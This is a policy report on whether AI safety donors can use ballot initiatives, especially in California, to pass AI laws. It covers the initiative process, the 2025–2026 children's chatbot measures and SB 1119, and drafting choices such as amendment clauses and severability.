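# Ballot initiatives as a way to spend money on AI safety law

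## What a ballot initiative is and why AI safety donors consider it

A ballot initiative is a proposed law or constitutional amendment that citizens place on the ballot by collecting signatures. If enough registered voters sign and a majority votes yes (a few states require more than a majority), the proposal becomes law even if the legislature and governor oppose it. Switzerland and about half of the US states use the process regularly, but few other places do. California adopted it in 1911. According to the California Secretary of State's *Statewide Initiative Guide* (2017), Governor Hiram Johnson had promised citizens a way to make law without the support of the governor or the legislature.

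That promise interests some donors who worry about AI. In 2024 and 2025 California's legislature passed two strict AI bills, one on catastrophic harm from the largest models and one on children's use of chatbots, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. An initiative doesn't need the governor's signature, but it does need money for lawyers, signature gatherers and advertising, which donors can provide.

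### Initiatives, referendums and legislative proposals

People often use "initiative" and "referendum" as synonyms, but American law distinguishes them by who wrote the text. In a referendum, voters decide on a law that the legislature has passed or proposed. Often the legislature itself puts the proposal on the ballot. Every state but Delaware requires a popular vote on constitutional amendments that the legislature proposes, according to the Initiative and Referendum Institute's *What Is Initiative and Referendum?* In the other type, the veto referendum, citizens who dislike a newly enacted law collect signatures to ask voters whether to keep it.

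A veto referendum is of little use to someone who wants a new AI law. It can only challenge laws that have already been enacted, so it cannot revive a bill the governor vetoed. It could be more useful to AI companies, which could petition against a law they failed to stop in the legislature. California gives them 90 days after enactment to do so.

The California Secretary of State (2026) certified 14 measures for the state's November 3, 2026 ballot, five from the legislature and nine from citizens' petitions. None is about AI.

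The table shows how many states allow each kind of citizen petition. The counts come from *Direct Initiative* and *States with initiative or referendum* on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics.

| Kind of measure | States | Direct to voters | Legislature first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiated statute | 21 | 14 | 9 (two states have both) |
| Initiated constitutional amendment | 18 | 16 | 2 |
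| Veto referendum | 23 | n/a | n/a |

Twenty-six states allow initiatives, veto referendums or both. Maryland and New Mexico have only the veto referendum, which leaves 24 states with initiatives, but Mississippi's process can't be used. Its constitution requires signatures from five congressional districts, the state has had only four since 2001, and its supreme court ruled in 2021 that no petition could meet the requirement. So 23 states have a working initiative process.

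An initiated statute makes ordinary law, while an initiated constitutional amendment changes the state constitution, usually needs more signatures, and can be undone only by another vote. An amendment would protect AI rules from a hostile legislature, but it would also make drafting mistakes harder to fix, and a definition of "large model" may be outdated within a few years. Donors don't have this choice in every state, since Florida and Illinois allow only amendments, while Alaska, Idaho, Maine, Utah, Washington and Wyoming allow only statutes.

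An indirect initiative goes to the legislature first and reaches voters only if the legislature does not adopt it. Ballotpedia's *One-fourth of indirect initiatives were approved by state legislatures* (2026) counted 40 of these between 2018 and 2025. Legislatures adopted ten, and voters approved 17 of the 30 that went to the ballot. If Maine's governor vetoes an initiative the legislature has adopted, it goes to the voters. Michigan's governor cannot veto an adopted initiative, and in 2018 the legislature there used one to repeal a wage law that Governor Rick Snyder wanted to keep. California has only direct initiatives.

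### The California calendar

The California Secretary of State's guide describes most of the steps below. The withdrawal deadline comes from the office's *November 3, 2026, General Election Calendar*.

1. Filing: the proponent (the person who files the initiative) sends the text to the attorney general with a $2,000 fee, refundable if the measure qualifies within two years.
2. Public comment: the attorney general posts the text for 30 days, and the proponent may amend it until five days after that.
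3. Title and summary: state analysts have 50 days from filing to estimate the fiscal effect, and the attorney general then has 15 days to issue the official title and summary.
4. Circulation: the proponent has up to 180 days to collect signatures.
5. Signature check: county officials verify the signatures, by random sample or by a full check.
6. Last day to withdraw: the proponent may pull the measure until 5 p.m. on the day of certification.
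7. Certification: the secretary of state certifies the measure on the 131st day before the election, which in 2026 was June 25.
8. The vote: a simple majority at the November general election decides.

Qualifying an initiative for the California ballot takes longer than it looks. For the 2026 ballot, the secretary of state suggested submitting signatures by April 17 if they were to be verified by random sample alone, according to Ballotpedia's *California Changes to Initiative Process and Requirements Initiative (2026)*. To allow 65 days for the official paperwork and the full 180 days for gathering signatures, a proponent would have had to file in mid-August 2025. California governors decide on many of the year's bills later, in September and October. A proponent who filed the day after Newsom vetoed the children's chatbot bill on October 13, 2025, could have had only about four months to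 gather signatures if officials took all the time the law allows.

If a measure misses the June date, its signatures still count. Once counties have verified enough of them, the measure becomes "eligible" and goes to the next general election. The California Secretary of State already lists one such measure, on home loans for University of California staff, for November 2028.

Since 1911, Californians have submitted 2,152 initiatives for a title and summary, according to *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025). About 19 percent collected enough signatures, and 35 percent of the 401 that reached the ballot passed, so roughly one filing in fifteen succeeded. That overall rate is a poor guide to what a well-funded campaign can expect, because filing is cheap and many proponents presumably never had the money to circulate a petition. The 35 percent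 pass rate is a better guide, since it counts only measures that had already collected enough signatures.

### Two vetoes and two signatures

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 (Senate Bill 1047) in February 2024 to regulate frontier AI, meaning the largest and most capable models. According to Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, it covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. They would also have had to be able to shut down models under their control. The bill would have created a state Board of Frontier Models as well.

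Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he said that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). His main objection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), was that a law aimed only at large and expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security." Senator Scott Wiener's office responded that the companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers."

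A year later Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, also by Wiener. It grew out of a report that independent experts had written to guide the state on frontier AI. Its official name, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, reflects the shift in emphasis from liability toward disclosure.

The children's bills followed a similar course within a single season. Assembly Bill 1064 (AB 1064), by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless the bots were "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges (quoted in Tech Policy Press). Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025, arguing that such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban on minors using these products (Newsday, 2025). Hours earlier, he had signed SB 243, a milder law that requires platforms to remind users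 that they are talking to a chatbot. AB 1064's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, blamed a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign by technology companies for the veto. Later that month, it released its own ballot initiative.

The legislature did not refuse in either case. SB 1047 passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate, on its final vote, 30 to 9, according to the bill history on FastDemocracy. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), a file of vetoed bills awaiting reconsideration, puts the Senate requirement at 27 votes, so the bill's 30 supporters there would have been enough if they had all voted to override. The 80-member Assembly would have needed 54 votes, six more than the bill received.

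An initiative bypasses both the legislature and the governor, though only the governor had blocked the AI safety bills. Both houses passed them by comfortable majorities before the governor vetoed them, which suggests that they had broad political support. If the legislature had been voting them down, a donor might suspect that the public did not want them either. An initiative avoids the veto, but its backers must ask millions of voters for the approval that a majority of legislators had already given.

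The argument for initiatives has limits, because California's ordinary process does produce AI law. Newsom signed more than twenty AI bills in two years, by Klaus and colleagues' count. He did not sign the strictest versions, so the benefit of an initiative is the difference between the law donors want and the one a governor will sign. That difference may be large, as it is between imposing liability and requiring disclosure, but it is smaller than the difference between the law donors want and no law at all. The vetoes also left room for later bills. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that Newsom promised to develop a new children's AI bill for 2026.

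California is also about to get a new governor. The Easy Voter Guide (2026) lists the governorship on the November 2026 ballot, and Newsom's successor takes office in January 2027. The next general election after November 2026 is on November 7, 2028. A donor who starts an initiative now would wait two years to get around a governor who will leave office within months, and in the meantime the legislature could send its bills to the new governor.

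### The case for and against

Donors knew the general case for initiatives before they considered AI. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to direct their giving by evidence of impact), describes initiatives as arguably a cheaper way to change law than lobbying, especially where powerful interest groups oppose the change. Initiatives also give their backers more control of the text. Legislators repeatedly amended SB 1047 on its way through the Assembly, whereas they may hold hearings on an initiative but cannot alter it or keep it off the ballot. It is less clear whether that control lasts once courts and later legislatures act. Supporters also hope for a public mandate that politicians would hesitate to weaken, but the early evidence for one is thin. In a poll of Californians in the summer of 2025, which Klaus and colleagues report, 46 percent were concerned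 about family members using AI for companionship and 43 percent were not. The question is narrow and some way from catastrophic risk, but the near-even split hardly amounts to a mandate. Finally, the law sets few limits on what donors may spend on a ballot measure, so a handful of wealthy people could pay for an entire campaign, though it is unclear how much that money would raise the chance of a yes vote.

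However, voters can only accept or reject a fixed text. The proponent's last chance to change it comes about five weeks after filing, often more than a year before the election. After that, no committee can fix a bad clause to win a wavering vote. Klaus and colleagues observe that voters in doubt tend to vote no, which is a serious handicap for a technical measure on an unfamiliar subject. It is unclear whether proponents can write AI rules that are simple enough to survive a campaign and precise enough to work. Since 2011 California has kept initiatives off primary ballots, so they can go to voters only once every two years unless there is a special election, and text filed in 2027 would have to suit the AI systems of 2029. The opponents are among the richest companies in the world. Like the donors, they can spend without limit, and they can file measures of their own, as OpenAI, the developer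 of ChatGPT, had done by December 2025. They may also have the easier task, because they may only need to sow doubt, while the donors have to persuade a majority.

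## The AI measures filed so far

In late 2025, four sponsors filed five AI initiatives in California for the November 2026 ballot. All five were proposed statutes, so each needed 546,651 valid signatures, or 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*. None appeared on the ballot, as the California Secretary of State's *Official Voter Information Guide* (2026) shows. One may still have helped to produce a law.

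### Two rival measures on children and chatbots

Jim Steyer, who founded and runs Common Sense Media, filed the California Kids AI Safety Act on October 22, 2025, nine days after Newsom vetoed AB 1064. It reused much of the vetoed bill's language and went further, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. According to the official summary in Ballotpedia's *California Prohibit Certain Uses of Artificial Intelligence by Minors and Smartphone Use*, companies would have had to assess and label the risks of AI products that children were likely to use. They could not have distributed products with an "unacceptable risk" to children, including certain companion chatbots. The measure would also have allowed new monetary penalties in lawsuits over harm to children, required consent before companies sold the data of anyone under 18 (up from 16), and banned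 students' smartphones at school.

OpenAI filed its own measure on December 5 through Thomas Hiltachk, a Sacramento lawyer. The *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (Hiltachk 2025) largely restated SB 243, the milder chatbot law that Newsom had signed in October. It would have required chatbot operators to tell minors that they were talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and maintain a protocol against content that encourages self-harm.

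Since those rules were already law, the measure's main effect would have come from its final clauses. Both OpenAI's measure and Common Sense's provided that if voters approved both, only the one with more yes votes would take effect. OpenAI's text named the California Kids AI Safety Act. If 55 percent of voters had approved Common Sense's measure and 57 percent had approved OpenAI's, California would have kept roughly the rules it already had. That made OpenAI's filing a countermeasure, a rival initiative written to weaken or cancel another on the same ballot. Critics called it manipulative, CalMatters reported.

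### The merged Parents & Kids Safe AI Act

On January 9, 2026, the two sponsors announced that they had combined their efforts. Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the author of the joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, but OpenAI's lawyers filed it. Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) is formally an amendment to OpenAI's December initiative. Amending saved time, because the measure received its official title on February 10, while a new filing on January 8 could have waited until mid-March. It also left Hiltachk as the proponent, with the legal power to withdraw the measure.

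The filed text amends the Business and Professions Code, not the state constitution, and the California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026) labels the measure an "initiative statute." As a statute, it needed 546,651 signatures. Early news reports disagreed about what kind of measure it was. CalMatters reported that it would amend the constitution and needed 874,641 signatures. Senator Steve Padilla, who had written SB 243, objected that a constitutional provision would be too hard to revise. His objection still had some force, because the measure itself restricted later changes.

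The measure applied to conversational AI products for consumers, including general assistants such as ChatGPT. Its main provisions were these:

- Companies would have to use technology that estimates a user's age range, or rely on an age signal from an operating system or app store. If they could not determine a user's age, they would have to apply default safeguards.
- Every year they would have to assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They would also have to publish a child safety policy.
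- Parents who linked their accounts to a child's could set time limits, turn off the chatbot's memory and block children under 13. By default, they would also receive an alert if the system detected a material risk of severe harm.
- Companies would have to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be human or sentient, or from encouraging children to keep secrets from their parents.
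- An independent auditor would examine each company annually at the company's expense and the company would send the report to the attorney general. Full reports would stay confidential, but the attorney general would publish industry-wide findings and short summaries.
- Companies could not show children "cross-context behavioral advertising," which in California privacy law means ads targeted by a person's activity on other companies' sites and apps. They could sell or share children's data only with a parent's consent.

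Two of these provisions were narrower than they sounded in the announcement. The sponsors promised to stop chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with minors, but the filed text restricted such role-play only if it involved sexually explicit content, told the child to engage in sexual conduct, or materially interfered with real relationships. The advertising ban, read literally, would not have covered ads based on what a child told the chatbot.

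Only the attorney general could enforce the new duties, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for willful misconduct or false information. People could not sue over violations of these duties or use them as the basis for a claim under California's general law against unfair business practices. They could still sue over violations of the older SB 243 rules, and individual families could still seek damages under other state laws. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026) estimated that regulation and enforcement would cost the state between millions and tens of millions of dollars a year.

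The legislature could amend the measure only by a two-thirds vote of each house, with the governor's signature, and only in ways consistent with its purposes. Common Sense's original measure had allowed changes by a simple majority. Common Sense also dropped its proposed bans on the riskiest chatbots and on smartphones, along with families' right to sue over its new rules. In return, it gained the support of OpenAI, whose lobbyists had fought AB 1064 a few months earlier, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

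### The critics and the sponsors' replies

On February 4, 2026, eight child-safety, consumer and technology groups wrote to the chairs of four legislative committees to object to the merged measure. Their letter, which Common Cause (2026) published, made eight objections, and the strongest were accurate about the filed text. The measure defined "severe harm" as significant physical injury due to suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Most of the duty to assess and reduce risks depended on that definition, so a company could have met much of the duty without considering emotional distress. The groups also objected that parents could not enforce the new rules themselves, and that the two-thirds requirement would make the law hard to strengthen as the technology changed.

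The signers' other legal readings are less convincing. They argued that the measure appeared to prevent class actions over harm to children. The clause preserves individual claims but neither preserves nor expressly prohibits class claims, so a court would have had to decide. The signers also complained that parents would be alerted only if the system was certain that a child "will" suffer harm, but the text requires an alert when there is a "material risk" of it. Finally, they argued that OpenAI, as a nonprofit, would probably escape the restrictions on selling data. That seems doubtful, because California and Delaware had already agreed to let OpenAI restructure as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.

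John Bennett, who directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and signed the letter, also objected to how the sponsors reached their deal. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, he complained that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI and left out groups that had been lobbying together for stronger laws. He said advocates usually start with a very strong proposal and then bargain in the legislature, so he was puzzled that Common Sense had started with a compromise.

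Common Sense did not answer the letter's specific objections. It told the public radio station KQED that no other state would have a stronger law on children and AI, whether voters or legislators enacted it. Steyer had already said that one joint measure would spare voters the confusion of two competing ones, and that he would use whatever political route worked. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that OpenAI partnered with Common Sense because the group had credibility with parents, voters and lawmakers, and because OpenAI needed public trust to operate.

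Steyer also suggested that he would rather not run the campaign. In Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*, he said that "in an ideal world" the legislature would quickly pass a similar bill, which "would save us a lot of money." This may explain why Common Sense accepted a weaker text. If the measure was mainly a way to make legislators act, its details mattered less than its chance of passing. But if the legislature had failed to act and voters had approved the measure, California would have been bound by the weaker text.

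### The bill that replaced the measure

Lehane expected signature gathering to begin in early February, but the measure never qualified. In March, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to "fully withdraw" it. The phrase suggests that OpenAI had already stepped back from the campaign without formally giving up the measure. The petition could legally circulate until early August, and signatures that came too late for 2026 would still have counted toward the 2028 election, so OpenAI could have revived the campaign if it disliked what the legislature was doing.

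The coalition mainly argued that companies should not write the rules for the harms their own products cause. At least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations, which they linked to ChatGPT. OpenAI had disclosed that more than a million users a week discussed suicidal thoughts with the chatbot.

Meanwhile, Padilla and Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan were working on SB 1119. Business groups opposed its early version but preferred the legislature to the ballot. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the bill "an important step in the right direction" and contrasted it with the recent ballot proposals. Child-safety advocates were divided. A California Senate committee analysis listed Encode AI, an AI policy advocacy group, as a supporter and the Children's Advocacy Institute,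 which had signed the February letter, as an opponent.

The right to sue remained in dispute until shortly before the vote. In April, the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026) announced that the bills on children's chatbots would let private parties sue. Legislators narrowed that right on the last Friday before the vote, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, which relied on Politico's reporting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to reach Newsom that week. It is unclear whether he influenced the changes, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two men had spoken directly.

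SB 1119 passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to Senator Steve Padilla's office. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, along with a dozen other bills on children's online safety (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Legislators called it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI publicly supported the bill.

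The law keeps much of the merged measure's structure, including age checks, risk assessments, parental controls and audits, but it is stricter in several ways. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that by default a child can use a companion chatbot for only one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those settings. The table compares the four texts.

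| | Common Sense measure | OpenAI measure | Merged measure | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Filed October 2025 | Filed December 2025 | Filed January 2026 | Signed September 2026 |
| Main protection for minors | Ban on "unacceptable risk" products | AI disclosure, break reminders, self-harm protocol | Age estimation, content safeguards, parental controls | Age checks, default time limits, parental controls |
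| Oversight | Risk assessments and labels | Annual report to the state | Annual independent audits | Independent audits |
| Private lawsuits | For actual harm to children | For violations of its rules | For SB 243 rules only | For four kinds of violation, including missed crisis referrals and parental alerts |
| Later changes by the legislature | Simple majority | Two thirds, consistent with its purposes | Two thirds, consistent with its purposes | Simple majority |

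It is hard to say how much the ballot measure contributed to SB 1119. In its statement of support, OpenAI described the bill as building on several of its earlier efforts, including its work on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The two texts also have a similar structure, which suggests some influence. However, Newsom had promised to develop a new children's AI bill in October 2025, before OpenAI filed anything, and the lawsuits against OpenAI gave both the company and the legislature other reasons to act. The measure's most plausible effect is on OpenAI's position. Its lobbyists opposed a children's chatbot bill in 2025, but in 2026 the company supported one that lets families sue.

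### Proposals to oversee AI developers

Two measures that Alexander Oldham filed on December 1, 2025 were more relevant to donors worried about catastrophic risk. One would have created a California AI Safety Commission with seven expert members. Large AI companies would have had to submit plans covering job losses, safety and loss of human control, and to notify the commission before expanding their systems' capabilities. The commission could have limited the expansion if a plan was inadequate, according to the official summary in Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. It could also have imposed fines and conducted audits. These powers would have been much stronger than the disclosure rules in SB 53.

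Oldham's other proposal would have created a Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission within the state Department of Justice. AI companies would have had to submit plans for the commission's approval, explaining how they would serve humanity or the public interest.

Oldham was cleared to collect signatures for the AI Safety Commission measure on February 5, 2026, and withdrew it three weeks later. Ballotpedia's timeline doesn't list a reason. The schedule alone would have been a serious obstacle, because the suggested submission date of April 17 left 71 days to gather 546,651 valid signatures, or about 7,700 a day. The accountability measure did not reach the ballot either.

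Poornima Ramarao, whose son Suchir Balaji had worked at OpenAI before his death in November 2024, filed a measure aimed more directly at the company. She filed it with the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, a group that supported tighter control of nonprofit AI developers. It would have created a Charitable Research Oversight Board with the power to reverse a research charity's conversion into a for-profit company. That power would have reached back to January 1, 2024, and so would have covered OpenAI's restructuring. The measure would also have required charities to keep using their research assets, including any they transferred, for the original charitable purpose.

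In an open letter on its website, the campaign asked Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Vitalik Buterin (a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum), Jeff Bezos and other rich people for funding. The measure did not qualify for the 2026 ballot. Filing is cheap, so these proposals are weak evidence that anyone was ready to fund them.

### A data center petition in Massachusetts

Massachusetts Petition 26-08 could affect AI developers by restricting the data centers that house their computers. It is one of fourteen petitions the attorney general has certified for the 2028 ballot, according to Legal 500's *Initial Massachusetts 2028 Ballot Questions Target Taxes, Technology, and Energy* (2026). Cities and towns could not permit a new or expanded data center unless the operator's electricity supplier guaranteed by contract that the facility would not raise other customers' electricity costs. The supplier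 would also have to guarantee that it would produce enough renewable energy to run the facility without taking renewable power from others. Operators would have to post financial guarantees to cover infrastructure costs if they closed or scaled back.

Neither the petition nor any of the other thirteen would regulate AI models. The petition could still slow AI development in the state by making large computing facilities more expensive or harder to build. An AI safety donor might welcome that, but developers could build elsewhere.

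Its backers must submit 74,574 signatures to local officials by November 18, 2026, and file them with the state by December 2. Massachusetts initiatives are indirect, so if legislators did not adopt the proposal, the backers would need a second round of signatures to put it before voters. Opponents could also challenge it in the state's highest court. Massachusetts will accept further petitions for the 2028 ballot until August 4, 2027, so an AI safety group could still submit its own.

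## Writing the measure and changing it after it passes

Most of the dispute over the children's AI measure was about how it defined harm, who could sue, and how large a majority the legislature would need to change it. The drafters of an initiative can settle such points without a committee or a hearing, but only for a short time. In California, the proponent can revise the text until about five weeks after filing.

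The text of a California initiative cannot change once its petition is circulating. The state constitution requires the petition to set forth the text of the proposed law, so each signature supports that exact wording. If the proponent corrected a definition halfway through, the earlier signers would not have endorsed the new version. A proponent who finds a mistake during circulation can either keep it or file again and start collecting signatures from zero.

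Some states allow small corrections to a proposed initiative. In Massachusetts, a majority of the sponsors can amend a proposed statute after the legislature declines to adopt it, according to Ballotpedia's *Legislative alteration*. They do not need new signatures, but they cannot materially change the statute's substance.

A small drafting error can make a whole law unenforceable. In 2016 Nevada voters approved background checks for more gun purchases. The text required the checks to go through the FBI, which did not take part, so the state could not apply the law. Nevada bars its legislature from changing an initiated statute for three years. Legislators passed a bill in 2019 to use the state's own system instead, but had to delay its effective date until January 2020, according to Ballotpedia's *Legislative alterations of ballot initiatives*.

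### The official title

California's attorney general, not the proponent, writes the title and summary that most voters read. The attorney general writes them before circulation begins and can write a different title for the voter guide. This happened with Proposition 22, a 2020 initiative backed by Uber, Lyft and DoorDash. According to *Castellanos v. State of California* (2023), a California Court of Appeal ruling on the measure, the petition was titled "Changes Employment Classification Rules for App-Based Transportation and Delivery Drivers," while the voter guide title was "Exempts App-Based Transportation and Delivery Companies from Providing Employee Benefits to Certain Drivers." The proponents sued to change the voter guide title and lost.

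Proposition 22 still passed with 58.6 percent of the vote after a very expensive campaign, so a measure can win despite an unwelcome title. The risk is probably greater for an AI measure, because few voters will know the subject and a title could describe the same proposal as "creates a new state agency" or "requires safety tests for the most powerful AI systems." The attorney general, who chooses the title, is also an elected politician with their own views. Proponents cannot control the choice, but they can poll several plausible titles before filing and drop provisions that would make a fair summary sound worse.

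### Statute or amendment

Outside California, sponsors often choose a constitutional amendment because they distrust the legislature. MultiState, a government affairs consultancy, reports that most initiatives now amend state constitutions for this reason. After Missouri legislators removed major parts of Proposition A, an initiated statute, its backers began preparing a constitutional version.

That reason is weaker in California, whose constitution already protects initiated statutes from the legislature. An amendment there needs 60 percent more signatures than a statute and adds little protection, so it makes sense mainly where a statute would conflict with the state constitution. Some other states also require a larger share of the vote for amendments. Bloomberg Government's *Impeding Citizen-Driven Initiatives Is Latest Election Law Fight* lists Colorado at 55 percent and Florida at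 60 percent.

### One subject

California's single-subject rule bars initiatives that cover more than one subject, but courts apply it leniently. A measure's provisions must be "reasonably germane" to a common theme, though they don't have to depend on one another. Voter confusion and logrolling (bundling unpopular provisions with popular ones) are not separate grounds for striking a measure down.

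A 120-page insurance initiative from 1988 failed the test. Most of it dealt with insurance costs, but a clause on pages 52 and 53 would have let public officials make decisions affecting insurers that had donated to their campaigns. The sponsor argued that everything in the measure concerned the insurance industry. The court replied that by this reasoning any two provisions about insurance would share a subject, and the rule would be meaningless.

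"Artificial intelligence" could fail as a theme in the same way. A measure that combined safety tests for frontier models with limits on children's chatbots could probably be defended as protecting the public from harmful AI systems, but a clause about political donations by AI companies would be much harder to defend. Other states' rules differ and can change. In June 2026 North Dakota voters adopted a single-subject rule for initiated constitutional amendments by 66 to 34 percent, according to Ballotpedia News' *At least eight ballot measures in 2026 will address state initiative* (2026).

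### Definitions, enforcement and lawsuits

Drafters of a frontier AI law have to settle some awkward definitions, such as when a retrained system becomes a new model and who counts as the developer when one company trains a model and another modifies it. They can save effort by borrowing from existing law. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

If an initiative borrows a definition from another law, the legislature could later change the initiative by rewriting that law. One California initiative statute, published by FindLaw, prevents this by tying its references to other statutes to their wording on July 1, 2023. The drawback of fixing the wording is that an initiative keeps the old definition after the rest of the law has changed.

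An initiative can assign enforcement to the attorney general, a new agency, private plaintiffs or some mixture. The attorney general already has lawyers but has many other laws to enforce. An agency can hire specialists and write rules if it has money. The initiative can appropriate that money, which is safer than relying on later budgets. In 2021 Missouri's legislature declined to fund a Medicaid expansion that voters had written into the state constitution a year earlier.

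Private lawsuits don't depend on a budget or on an official's priorities, which is partly why companies resist them. Legislators narrowed the right to sue in SB 1119 shortly before the final vote, which nobody could have done to an initiative already circulating for signatures. Opponents can, however, tell voters that a measure with a right to sue will enrich lawyers. Lawsuits over injuries also do little about catastrophic risk, because they come after the harm. A right to sue over a missing safety plan or a skipped audit would be more useful to donors worried about that risk, but few laws offer one.

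### Severability and rival measures

Under a severability clause, the rest of a law survives if a court strikes down part of it. Proposition 22 had such a clause, but Liu (2024) explains in *Castellanos v. State of California* that the entire measure would fall if a court invalidated any part of section 7451, which made drivers independent contractors. This exception made commercial sense because the companies would not have wanted to owe drivers the measure's new benefits if they also had to treat them as employees.

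Drafters of an AI safety measure have no reason to take that risk, and they have good reason to expect courts to strike down parts of the measure. Klaus and colleagues note that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to start legal challenges to state AI laws he considers too burdensome. If a court struck down limits on releasing models, a severability clause could keep the reporting and audit duties in force.

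Sponsors must also decide what happens if voters approve a rival measure. Under the California Constitution, if two approved measures conflict, the provisions of the one with more yes votes prevail. Clauses in the Common Sense and OpenAI measures went further and would have voided every provision of the measure with fewer votes, including any that did not conflict. Such a clause helps a sponsor who expects to get more votes than the rival. A sponsor who expects to get fewer would do better to leave it out and hope that some provisions survive, although the rival measure may contain the same kind of clause.

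### Who can change the law after the vote

Article II, section 10(c) of California's constitution bars the legislature from amending or repealing an initiative statute unless voters approve the change or the initiative permits it. The rule dates from a 1946 measure, and Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 12, Legislative Alteration of Voter-Approved Initiatives Amendment (1946)* records the wording it added. An initiative with no amendment clause therefore stays as written at least until the next time voters can consider a change. Most sponsors include a clause and choose how much the legislature may change.

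In most other states, the state constitution or a statute sets the rule and the sponsor has no say. Ballotpedia describes the rules in the 21 states with initiated statutes:

| What the legislature may do | States |
|---|---|
| Amend or repeal at any time by simple majority | Colorado, Idaho, Maine, Massachusetts, Missouri, Montana, Ohio, Oklahoma, Oregon, South Dakota, Utah |
| Amend at any time by simple majority, but not repeal for two years | Alaska, Wyoming |
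| Change nothing for three years | Nevada |
| Amend or repeal by two thirds at first, then by simple majority | Washington (after two years), North Dakota (after seven) |
| Amend or repeal only by a supermajority | Arkansas and Nebraska (two thirds), Michigan (three quarters) |
| Amend by three quarters to further the initiative's purpose, with voters deciding anything else | Arizona |
| Change nothing without voters, unless the initiative permits it | California |

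States differ in how freely legislators can change an initiative after it passes, which matters to a donor choosing where to spend. Ohio voters legalized cannabis by a 15-point margin, but the state's 2025–2027 budget then repealed the law's social equity and jobs program, according to *Constitutional Limits on Legislative Overrides of Statutory Initiatives in Ohio* (2025). The article questions the common view that Ohio's legislature has unlimited power to make such changes, but legislators have so far acted as if they have that power.

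According to Ballotpedia's state-by-state counts, legislatures have altered about one in six of the initiated statutes approved since 2010 in the eleven states that don't limit such changes, and about one in twenty in the ten that do. The comparison is rough because the counts include both repairs, such as Nevada's to its gun law, and hostile repeals. California's count of two is also probably too low, since it omits later changes to the state's privacy law.

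One proposal in the California Legislature would have let legislators change any initiative after four years if the share of each house in favor exceeded the share of voters who had approved the initiative. The state constitution has no such rule, but a sponsor could write the same formula into an initiative's amendment clause.

### Proposition 24: a simple majority and an agency

Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act, passed in November 2020 with 56 percent of the vote. It expanded a 2018 privacy law that the legislature had passed in exchange for the withdrawal of an earlier initiative. The legislature can amend the act by a simple majority of each house, with the governor's signature, if the change is consistent with the act's purposes and furthers them. Because those purposes include strengthening privacy rights, amendments that weaken privacy rights are not allowed.

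The clause makes the act easy to strengthen and hard to weaken. Legislators have used it several times. In 2024, without needing a ballot campaign, they added data from a person's nervous system to the act's list of sensitive information and specified that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can reproduce it.

Courts enforce this kind of limit. Proposition 103, a 1988 insurance initiative, also allowed only amendments that furthered its purposes. The legislature later exempted surety insurance, a form of financial guarantee, and declared that the exemption furthered the initiative's purpose by clarifying the measure. The California Supreme Court rejected that claim in 1995.

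Proposition 24 also created the California Privacy Protection Agency and gave it at least $10 million a year, adjusted for the cost of living. The initiative's only sentence on automated decisions requires the agency to write rules giving people access to information about these decisions and a right to opt out of them. The agency wrote all the other details, and the resulting rules are the closest an initiative has come to regulating AI.

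The rules apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human judgment in important decisions about a person, such as decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs or health care. From January 2027, businesses must tell people before using such a system, explain on request how it works, and let them opt out, with exceptions for some hiring decisions and for businesses that offer an appeal to a human. The rules don't address catastrophic risk, but they show that voters can authorize regulation of a technology without defining it themselves.

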